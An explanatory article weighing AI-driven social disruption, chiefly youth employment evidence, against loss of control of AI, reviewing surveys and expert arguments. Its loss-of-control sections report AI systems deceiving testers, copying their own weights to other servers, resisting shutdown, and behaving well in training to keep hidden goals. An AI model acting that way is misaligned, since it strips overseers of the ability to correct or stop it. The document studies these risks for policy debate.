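# Public and expert views on social disruption from AI and on loss of control

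## The two concerns and how surveys compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two different concerns, social disruption and loss of control. Social disruption is harm to work, information, politics or relationships from AI systems in use now or expected within a few years. Loss of control is a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Researchers, companies and campaigners have argued for years over which concern deserves priority, and since 2023 the debate has had a wide public audience. Pollsters and academics have asked AI researchers, forecasters and ordinary citizens what they fear. These surveys are easy to misread because people draw the line between the two concerns in different places, and because questions about worry, odds and votes measure different things.

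### What the two terms cover

Social disruption from AI affected freelance writers early. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, cites a study of one online labour platform. Four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the study found, writing jobs on the platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Children have also been affected. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, cites a UNICEF figure that in one year, 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI).

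Loss of control has no such casualty figures, so its examples are scenarios. In one, a company lets an AI agent run its computers. The agent has a goal its developers never intended, gives misleading answers when they test it, copies itself to machines elsewhere and blocks every attempt to shut it down. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to new servers. In a second scenario, firms, courts and ministries hand one decision after another to AI systems, until the people nominally in charge can no longer do without the systems or overrule them. Bengio and colleagues call the first kind active loss of control and the second, which involves no defiance by the AI, passive.

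The Singapore AI Safety Institute adds that people may release highly autonomous agents on purpose, a route that fits neither description well. It points to projects in which agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. In July 2026 the institute still treated such findings as early evidence about separate capabilities, not as evidence that existing systems could cause full loss of control.

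Social disruption and loss of control are both distinct from existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Some experts think loss of control could lead to one of these outcomes. But self-funding AI agents that nobody could delete would count as loss of control even if the worst harm they did was fraud.

### Soon or later, moderate or extreme, people or machines

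Writers on AI often call disruption the "short-term" problem and loss of control the "long-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that these labels bundle together at least four things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. This has led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In one of the paper's examples, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about how severe the effects of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) could be, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon.

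That list of four omits a further contrast, between misuse, which is harm that people do with AI as a tool, and harm that AI systems do on their own. This contrast, too, gets confused with timing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the claim that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it. That claim links who does the harm to when it happens, but the two can vary independently.

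That leaves three contrasts to keep separate: soon or later, moderate or extreme, and caused by people using AI or by AI acting on its own. Three cases show how poorly these contrasts correspond to one another.

Mass unemployment within five years would be both soon and extreme, so "disruption" does not refer only to milder risks. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to offset job losses, while others argue that AI able to outperform people at nearly every task would cut wages and employment sharply. Mass unemployment also does not fit the third contrast, because it would result from employers using a product as the seller intended, without criminal misuse or AI escaping human control. Bengio and colleagues classify this separately as systemic risk, meaning risk that results from widespread deployment across society and the economy. On some accounts, disruption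 on that scale would also make loss of control more likely.

An AI-assisted pandemic would also be extreme, but people would cause it deliberately. A small group could follow a chatbot's laboratory instructions and release a virus, and millions might die without any AI system having escaped human control. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could wipe out humanity may be thinking of such an attack, and it would be a mistake to count that answer as fear of loss of control.

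In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone described "long-term" issues as those that people tended to place far in the future. By 2025, not everyone placed loss of control that far away. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of the 2026 document, quoted an assessment that expert opinion on loss of control "within the next several years" ranged from implausible to likely. For those who consider it likely, loss of control and social disruption are both concerns for the same few years.

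Timing and severity therefore distinguish the two concerns poorly, and a better test is whether people can still fix the problem. A government can tax or ban a technology that destroys jobs, or compensate the people who lose them, even if it does so badly, but after loss of control, by definition, nobody has a clear way to fix the problem.

### The 2023 statement and the first replies

The dispute over which concern should take priority predates ChatGPT. Prunkl and Whittlestone had already found one camp dismissing long-term concerns as overblown and a distraction, while some in the other camp said long-term problems were far more important than near-term ones. The dispute reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then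 OpenAI's leading model. Three days later, four researchers known for an earlier critique of large language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the letter focused on imagined digital minds and passed over harms already under way: worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people.

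On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement was deliberately short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, the Columbia Journalism Review explained, and because the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, thought a long list of remedies would dilute the message. The statement therefore specifies how severe the outcome could be, but not when it might happen or whether a person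 or a machine would be to blame.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and two co-authors replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023), taking up the question of urgency, which the statement had left open. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories surely thought runaway AI was still some way off, since otherwise the company heads among them should have been shutting down their data centres. They also expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to do any given harm well before a rogue AI could. They did not call extinction impossible, but wanted it to be part of the conversation without dominating it.

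Other replies were harsher. In June, an editorial in the journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, blamed doomsday talk for feeding a race between nations and for letting a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) disputed the editorial in July. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real dangers. The magazine's February 2024 print edition retitled the piece "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". That title summarizes what researchers now call the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces concern about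 its immediate harms.

The two sides were closer on policy than the headlines suggested. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". In the press release, Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that needed addressing. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* went further and endorsed the AI Now Institute's proposals on legal liability. The institute's director, Amba Kak, had complained in Nature's editorial that tech leaders' letters limited who counts as an expert.

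Few research papers take up the dispute either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms, and AI safety, which mostly anticipates future ones. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. By that measure, 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantially with the dispute, and only 32 aimed to discredit the other side.

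### Five ways to ask

Surveys use five main kinds of question. The simplest asks people to rate their worry. A pollster might ask, "How worried are you that AI will put large numbers of people out of work?", offer four answers from "not at all" to "very", and then ask the same question about AI escaping human control. Researchers can compare a person's worry about the two risks on one scale, and track it over the years if the wording stays the same. But respondents don't have to prioritize, so they can say they are very worried about everything. Their answers also combine how likely they think an outcome is with how bad they think it would be.

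A similar type of question asks people whether they agree with a statement. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk to rate their agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, quoted word for word, using five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agreement shows that a respondent considers extinction risk a priority, but not whether they would put it ahead of job losses.

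A closed-list question forces the choice by offering a fixed list of answers: "Which of these concerns you most about AI: job losses, false information, loss of privacy, damaged relationships, or AI escaping human control?" The result is a ranking, though one that depends heavily on how the list cuts up the subject. Suppose 68 of 100 respondents spread themselves evenly over the four kinds of disruption, 17 to each, and the other 32 pick loss of control. Loss of control tops the chart, although two people in three chose some form of disruption. The tally also hides second choices, and it cannot separate mild concern from dread. (Small changes of wording can move answers to any of these questions.)

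An open-text question, such as "What, if anything, worries you most about AI?", lets respondents answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the replies into categories. This is the best way to find out what comes to mind unprompted, but it tends to miss what people would worry about if someone raised it, since few will write down a danger they have never heard described. Researchers also have to interpret ambiguous replies. For example, "AI taking over" could mean taking over office work or taking control of the world.

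In probability questions, respondents give the per cent chance that a stated outcome will happen. A widely used version, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reads, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." Numerical answers make it possible to compare groups and, for events that come due, to check forecasts against what happened, but nobody will be able to check this forecast in time for the result to be useful. The wording also sets no deadline and doesn't specify how the outcome would happen, so an engineered pandemic counts as much as a machine takeover. A low probability doesn't necessarily mean low concern, since a person may consider a 3% chance of extinction worse than an 80% chance of mass layoffs.

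Small additions to a question can change what the answers mean. Kestin and Soares adapted the question for their audience by asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes the answer a conditional probability. Someone who puts extinction at 40% if nobody intervenes and 5% if governments do, and who thinks the two equally likely, should answer 40% to the adapted question and 22.5% to the original. Kestin and Soares also had respondents choose from seven bands instead of giving their own number. They counted the lowest band, "under 5%", as 2.5%, so a respondent who thinks the odds are one in a million is counted the same as one who thinks they are 4%.

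The fifth method is to ask people to rank AI against other political issues, with a question such as "Which of these will matter most to your vote: the cost of living, health care, immigration, crime, climate change or AI?" Researchers use it to measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people relative to others. Of the five methods, it is the most useful for a politician deciding which issues to focus on. It is a poor measure of how dangerous people think AI is, because a voter can be very frightened of AI and still vote based on the cost of living. A single entry for AI can also combine the two concerns, since the people who choose it may include both a translator who has lost her clients and a student who expects AI to end the world.

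## The case for putting disruption from present AI first

People who put social disruption first usually argue that present AI systems already do observable harm, which falls hardest on those with the least power to avoid it. They say governments know how to deal with much of this harm, whereas warnings about loss of control don't specify how it would happen and offer nothing researchers can check. Because they think policy should follow evidence, they would address the observable harms first. The best-known defenders rely on different parts of this argument, and researchers have tested the claim about observable harm most thoroughly for employment.

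### AI as a normal technology

The most developed version of the case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan (one of Lazar's co-authors in 2023) and Sayash Kapoor. It treats AI as one more technology that societies will absorb gradually. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. In their sense, major technologies such as electricity and the internet are normal too.

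Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own speed limits. A sudden jump in capability therefore need not cause sudden effects. A new model might read X-rays better than any radiologist, but a hospital would still have to buy a product based on it, test it on its own patients, retrain staff and satisfy its insurers before anyone's job changed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to stay in control throughout, with supervising AI making up more and more of human work. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

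Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect harms like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and are wary of strong precautions against loss of control. A rule allowing only three licensed companies to build advanced models, for example, might add some safety if superintelligence were coming, but if AI is a normal technology, it would mainly make those companies very powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures would make things much worse in that case. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call their picture of AI's future the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

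Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers for their biggest worry, and only about 3% named existential risk. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, explains the team's position in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*. The team values the researchers' answers because they are close to the technology and influence where it goes, not because they can forecast it. The researchers worried mainly about how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory, and Karanam argues that an honest public conversation should start there.

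### Fewer jobs for the youngest workers

The best evidence of harm to workers concerns people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, roughly the share of a job's tasks that a language model could speed up substantially. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

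Roughly half of the 19% gap reflects growth in other occupations, and the fall in employment came mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.

Several details point to AI as a cause. The gap stood at 15% in July 2025 and kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The falls were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where people use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, which is much of what beginners have to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

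Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, followed workers aged 22 to 24 and grouped employers by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, young people's employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it was calculated as a share of a smaller young workforce.

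None of this amounts to mass unemployment. Total employment in the ADP records grew by about 6% over the period, and employment in even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, found that unemployment rates nationwide had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

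### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is larger in ADP's records, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys.

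The timing is a problem for the AI explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, and Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. SIEPR reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other explanations, the fall among beginners became noticeable only in 2024. That date fits AI better, because by then the models had improved a lot and more firms were using them.

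Deming and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suspect remote work. Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026). *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) attributes 64% of the recent rise among young graduates to remote work. The bank's economists reason that managers find it harder to train beginners at a distance and so prefer experienced staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they compared occupations that people can do from home with those they can't. In the occupations people can do from home, young graduates' unemployment rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while older workers' unemployment fell slightly. In the other occupations, there was little gap between young and old.

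The two explanations are hard to tell apart because many jobs that people can do from home, such as software development, are also jobs that AI can help with. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work.

Results from the Nordic countries are mixed. Hernæs and Kostøl's *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps* (2026) examined all private-sector employment in Norway, where people use AI more than almost anywhere else in Europe. Between October 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed. The paper found no clear gap for young workers, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. A second Norwegian study, described in Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026), found a slight but statistically insignificant effect on beginners. However, Hernæs and Kostøl cite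 Swedish researchers who copied the American design and found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% by the first half of 2025.

The strongest evidence against the AI explanation comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official pay records up to December 2024. Other studies infer AI's influence from the type of job, but this one compared workers and firms that used chatbots with those that didn't. It ruled out average effects on users' earnings larger than 2%. Jobs for young workers had also fallen in Denmark's exposed occupations, but the firms adopting AI were not responsible for the fall. AI could still have contributed indirectly, since a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to automate their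 work next year or because it has lost customers to a rival that uses AI. Comparing firms by their own use of AI would miss both effects. The records also stop before the more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the American graduates who entered the job market in summer 2026. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with those of the previous four summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. None of these comparisons showed an unusual rise in unemployment. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. These findings are compatible with the payroll evidence, because a computer science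 graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed, even though AI may have kept her out of the career she trained for.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* finds the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a reasonable conclusion about what AI has caused. But the fall in entry-level hiring is well documented, at least in the United States, and the main open question is how much of it AI caused. The premise that AI's harms are already observable therefore holds only in a weak form for entry-level work.

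However, the normal-technology view predicts roughly this kind of weak effect on employment. SIEPR reports a Census Bureau estimate that about 20% of American firms use AI. Only 5% of firms report any effect on their employment, with as many gains as losses. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI while weakening the claim that AI has already caused a jobs crisis.

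### Unequal harms and available remedies

Researchers have also measured harms outside the job market. In one experiment that SIEPR describes, researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled entrepreneurs ended up with lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. Better performers picked out the suggestions that did. Another study found that scientists who adopt AI publish more papers, but that adoption narrows the range of topics scientists study and reduces their engagement with one another. The harm to science is real but hard to weigh, because nobody knows which discoveries the neglected topics would have produced.

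The Kenyan result and the figures on young workers support the premise that AI's harms fall unequally. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) argues more broadly that marginalized populations bear the economic effects of chatbots. But AI doesn't always favour people who are already ahead. In a call-centre study, an AI assistant helped novice and less-skilled staff resolve 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained nothing and the quality of their answers fell slightly. Whether AI widens or narrows a gap seems to depend on whether its advice is good enough for a beginner to follow without checking.

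The claim that remedies exist is strongest where it is clear what was done wrong and who did it. A legislature can make it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes of children and can fine a company whose app produces them. Unemployment benefits and retraining can help workers who lose their jobs for any reason. Preventing the loss of entry-level jobs is harder, because the right measure depends on the cause, which is disputed. If remote work is the main cause, a tax on automation would do little for graduates, but bringing trainees back to the office might help them a lot.

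### The complaint about missing mechanisms

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the odds of extinction, and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He says the scenarios didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. In a version of the distraction hypothesis, he argues that such vagueness is dangerous because people use it as a "smokescreen" that hides duller but more urgent problems.

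Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their predictions. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that knowing whether researchers take the risk seriously is useful and need not take attention away from other questions. In her view, the different concerns together form a single reason to be careful.

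Van Erven's criticism is a fair objection to the survey question but a less fair one to the wider argument that humans could lose control of AI, since researchers have described ways this could happen and have seen parts of them in the laboratory. Concerns on the other side can also be vague, as Karanam found that researchers who worried about misuse rarely explained who would misuse AI, or for what.

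### Objections and replies

Harms that people can observe are not necessarily the largest they face. A town that records a dozen road accidents a month and no dam failures may still have more to fear from a cracked dam upstream. Defenders of the disruption-first view can reply that engineers know how to inspect a dam, while a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% has nothing comparable to base that estimate on. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't justify acting as if the chance were zero, which is what a policy of waiting for better evidence does in the meantime.

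By the time there is conclusive evidence of loss of control, it may also be too late to act on it. Some protections, such as the containment dome of a nuclear reactor, only work if people build them before the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, which is useful whichever kind of harm arrives. For example, backup systems that keep a hospital running during a cyberattack work equally well whether a criminal or an AI agent launched it. But resilience is only enough if people can still recover, and the definition of loss of control implies that they might not be able to.

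Other critics say that sceptics have underestimated AI itself. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has largely refused to engage with the technology, treating it as something to hate, mock and ignore. A blogger who writes as oliviahelens suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Putting disruption first because AI will never be capable of much is no longer defensible, since scores on software engineering tests cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024.

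Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has never relied on AI progress being slow. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization, STABL, and said they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call advanced AI transformative but still hold that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They go on to ask how regulators could make testing faster.

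Kapoor and colleagues are awkward allies for anyone who mainly wants to protect people from disruption. They criticize those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example, since they consider the cars safer than human drivers. They also criticize AI companies for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's fiercest opponents share this assumption. Their tone has become much less relaxed since 2025. The original essay said that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies, whereas the new one says that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, because the new essay calls for changes to institutions rather than to the pace of AI development.

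Their argument is weakest for AI companies themselves. A hospital's purchasing rules don't slow a company that uses its own models to build better ones, and loss of control could begin there before most of the economy had adopted the new models. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously and want to measure it. They see rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, and a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, since many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI being able to do this research.

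## The case for putting loss of control first

People who put loss of control first usually accept that social disruption is more likely. Their argument has four premises: loss of control could be irreversible, its probability is not negligible, it may happen within years, and precautions work only if people take them beforehand. The premise about timing matters most for deciding priority, because if the danger were fifty years away, governments could deal with unemployment first and still have decades to prepare.

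### An outcome people might not be able to reverse

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that wants governments to act aggressively against superintelligence, holds the most pessimistic version of this view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes the institute's case in four steps: AI will keep improving beyond the human level; superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals; those goals will very likely be the wrong ones; and a system with the wrong goals that outclasses people in science, business and war would be lethal. To support the first step, it cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human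 extinction.

The case for putting loss of control first doesn't require high confidence. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of disaster at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Giving each step a 50% chance instead results in about 6%, which is still too high to ignore.

Loss of control would be irreversible if the AI system could stop people from correcting it. When a bank's software fails, engineers can take it offline and restore the records, but they couldn't do the same with an AI system that could foresee and prevent the attempt. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that it would be hard for humanity to recover.

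Not every loss of control would be so final. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The world economy could probably absorb that loss, although he expects the damage to grow if AI becomes more powerful without proper safeguards. Some disruption is also permanent for the people it affects. A graduate who misses the first ten years of a career can't get them back, even if the government later changes its policies.

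### Why the odds might not be small

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals and values), publicly agreed with him. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, but said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

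In his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger explained why he was calm about existing models but alarmed about later ones. Most models of the time seemed fairly well aligned to him, and people could still read what they did and judge whether it was acceptable. He expects such checks to become impossible once systems are smarter than their supervisors. The bad behaviour that researchers had found was also easy to detect, so correcting it taught them little about correcting behaviour they couldn't see.

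Training AI on long tasks in the real world worries Hubinger most. Suppose a company trains a model to run a business and rewards it for profit after several years. Money, influence and avoiding being switched off help with almost any long-term goal, so the training favours systems that seek them. A system that already had its own goals would then have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers would not change those goals. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of this route leading to catastrophe at 20–25%. He put the risk that training brings out a harmful character the model has picked up from its data at 10–15%, and the risk that harmful goals emerge when a model only learns to predict text at 5–10%. By late 2025 he had lowered the last figure to 1–5%, because larger models had not shown the problem.

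That revision shows that evidence can change his estimates. But they are still judgements, and he does not calculate his figure for extinction from them. Sceptics can also read his essay as good news, since it reports that the models people use are mostly well behaved. Hubinger answers that companies had done little of the training he fears most, so its dangers had not had a chance to appear. He proposes to test this by creating small, harmful models in the laboratory and studying how their behaviour develops.

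### Precautions that have to come early

Some of the necessary work has to be done before a crisis. Hubinger hopes AI systems will eventually do much of the research on alignment, but developers would first have to make sure those systems were trustworthy. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a still-developing superintelligence, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

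A precaution can also come too early. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down is useful only after models are capable enough to study and before they are too capable to control, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

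### Where Bengio, Hubinger and Amodei differ

Yoshua Bengio is the least willing to accept risk. In an AFP interview published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called for safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution. His open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), states that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This makes more sense as a refusal to let companies trade a chance of catastrophe against the benefits of their products than as a literal rule, which would forbid almost any advanced AI, including the kind that his own non-profit, LawZero, is trying to make safe.

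In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that people can never reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them very small. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. This is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which can be read as a forecast of how careful people will actually be. The two differ more in confidence. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, while Hubinger stresses that nobody yet has a plan for doing so with superintelligence.

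They also disagree about who should do the work. Amodei opposes a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Bengio rejects the argument that each company or country must win the race because its rivals would be worse. He urges staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies, although he grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. Hubinger has stayed, saying that Anthropic is trying its best. His former colleague Joe Benton left for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company invest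 too little in safety.

Putting loss of control first is compatible with taking other risks seriously. Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's main risks, next to loss of control and misuse. His main proposal, a slower pace, would also give workers and governments more time to adapt.

Amodei's critics distrust him for opposite reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf's objection is a good reason to keep Amodei from writing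 the rules alone, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because Bengio and Benton describe a similar danger and have no AI company to protect.

### A worked comparison

People usually compare a likely harm with an unlikely disaster by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that AI puts 200 million people out of work for years, and a 1% chance that loss of control kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. The expected losses are 160 million jobs (0.8 × 200 million) and 8 million lives (0.01 × 800 million).

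Comparing the two requires deciding how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. If long unemployment takes away 5% of the value of ten years of someone's life, the loss equals half a year of life. If an early death takes away 50 years, one death is as bad as 100 lost jobs. At that rate, the disruption is equivalent to 1.6 million deaths, and the disaster is five times as bad. Someone who thinks unemployment does ten times as much damage would equate one death with ten lost jobs. The disruption would be equivalent to 16 million deaths, twice the expected number from the disaster.

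The table shows which expected loss is larger at different probabilities and exchange rates.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected deaths | 10 lost jobs = 1 death | 100 lost jobs = 1 death | 1,000 lost jobs = 1 death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | Disruption | Disruption | Disruption |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | Disruption | Disruption | Loss of control |
| 1% | 8 million | Disruption | Loss of control | Loss of control |
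| 10% | 80 million | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |

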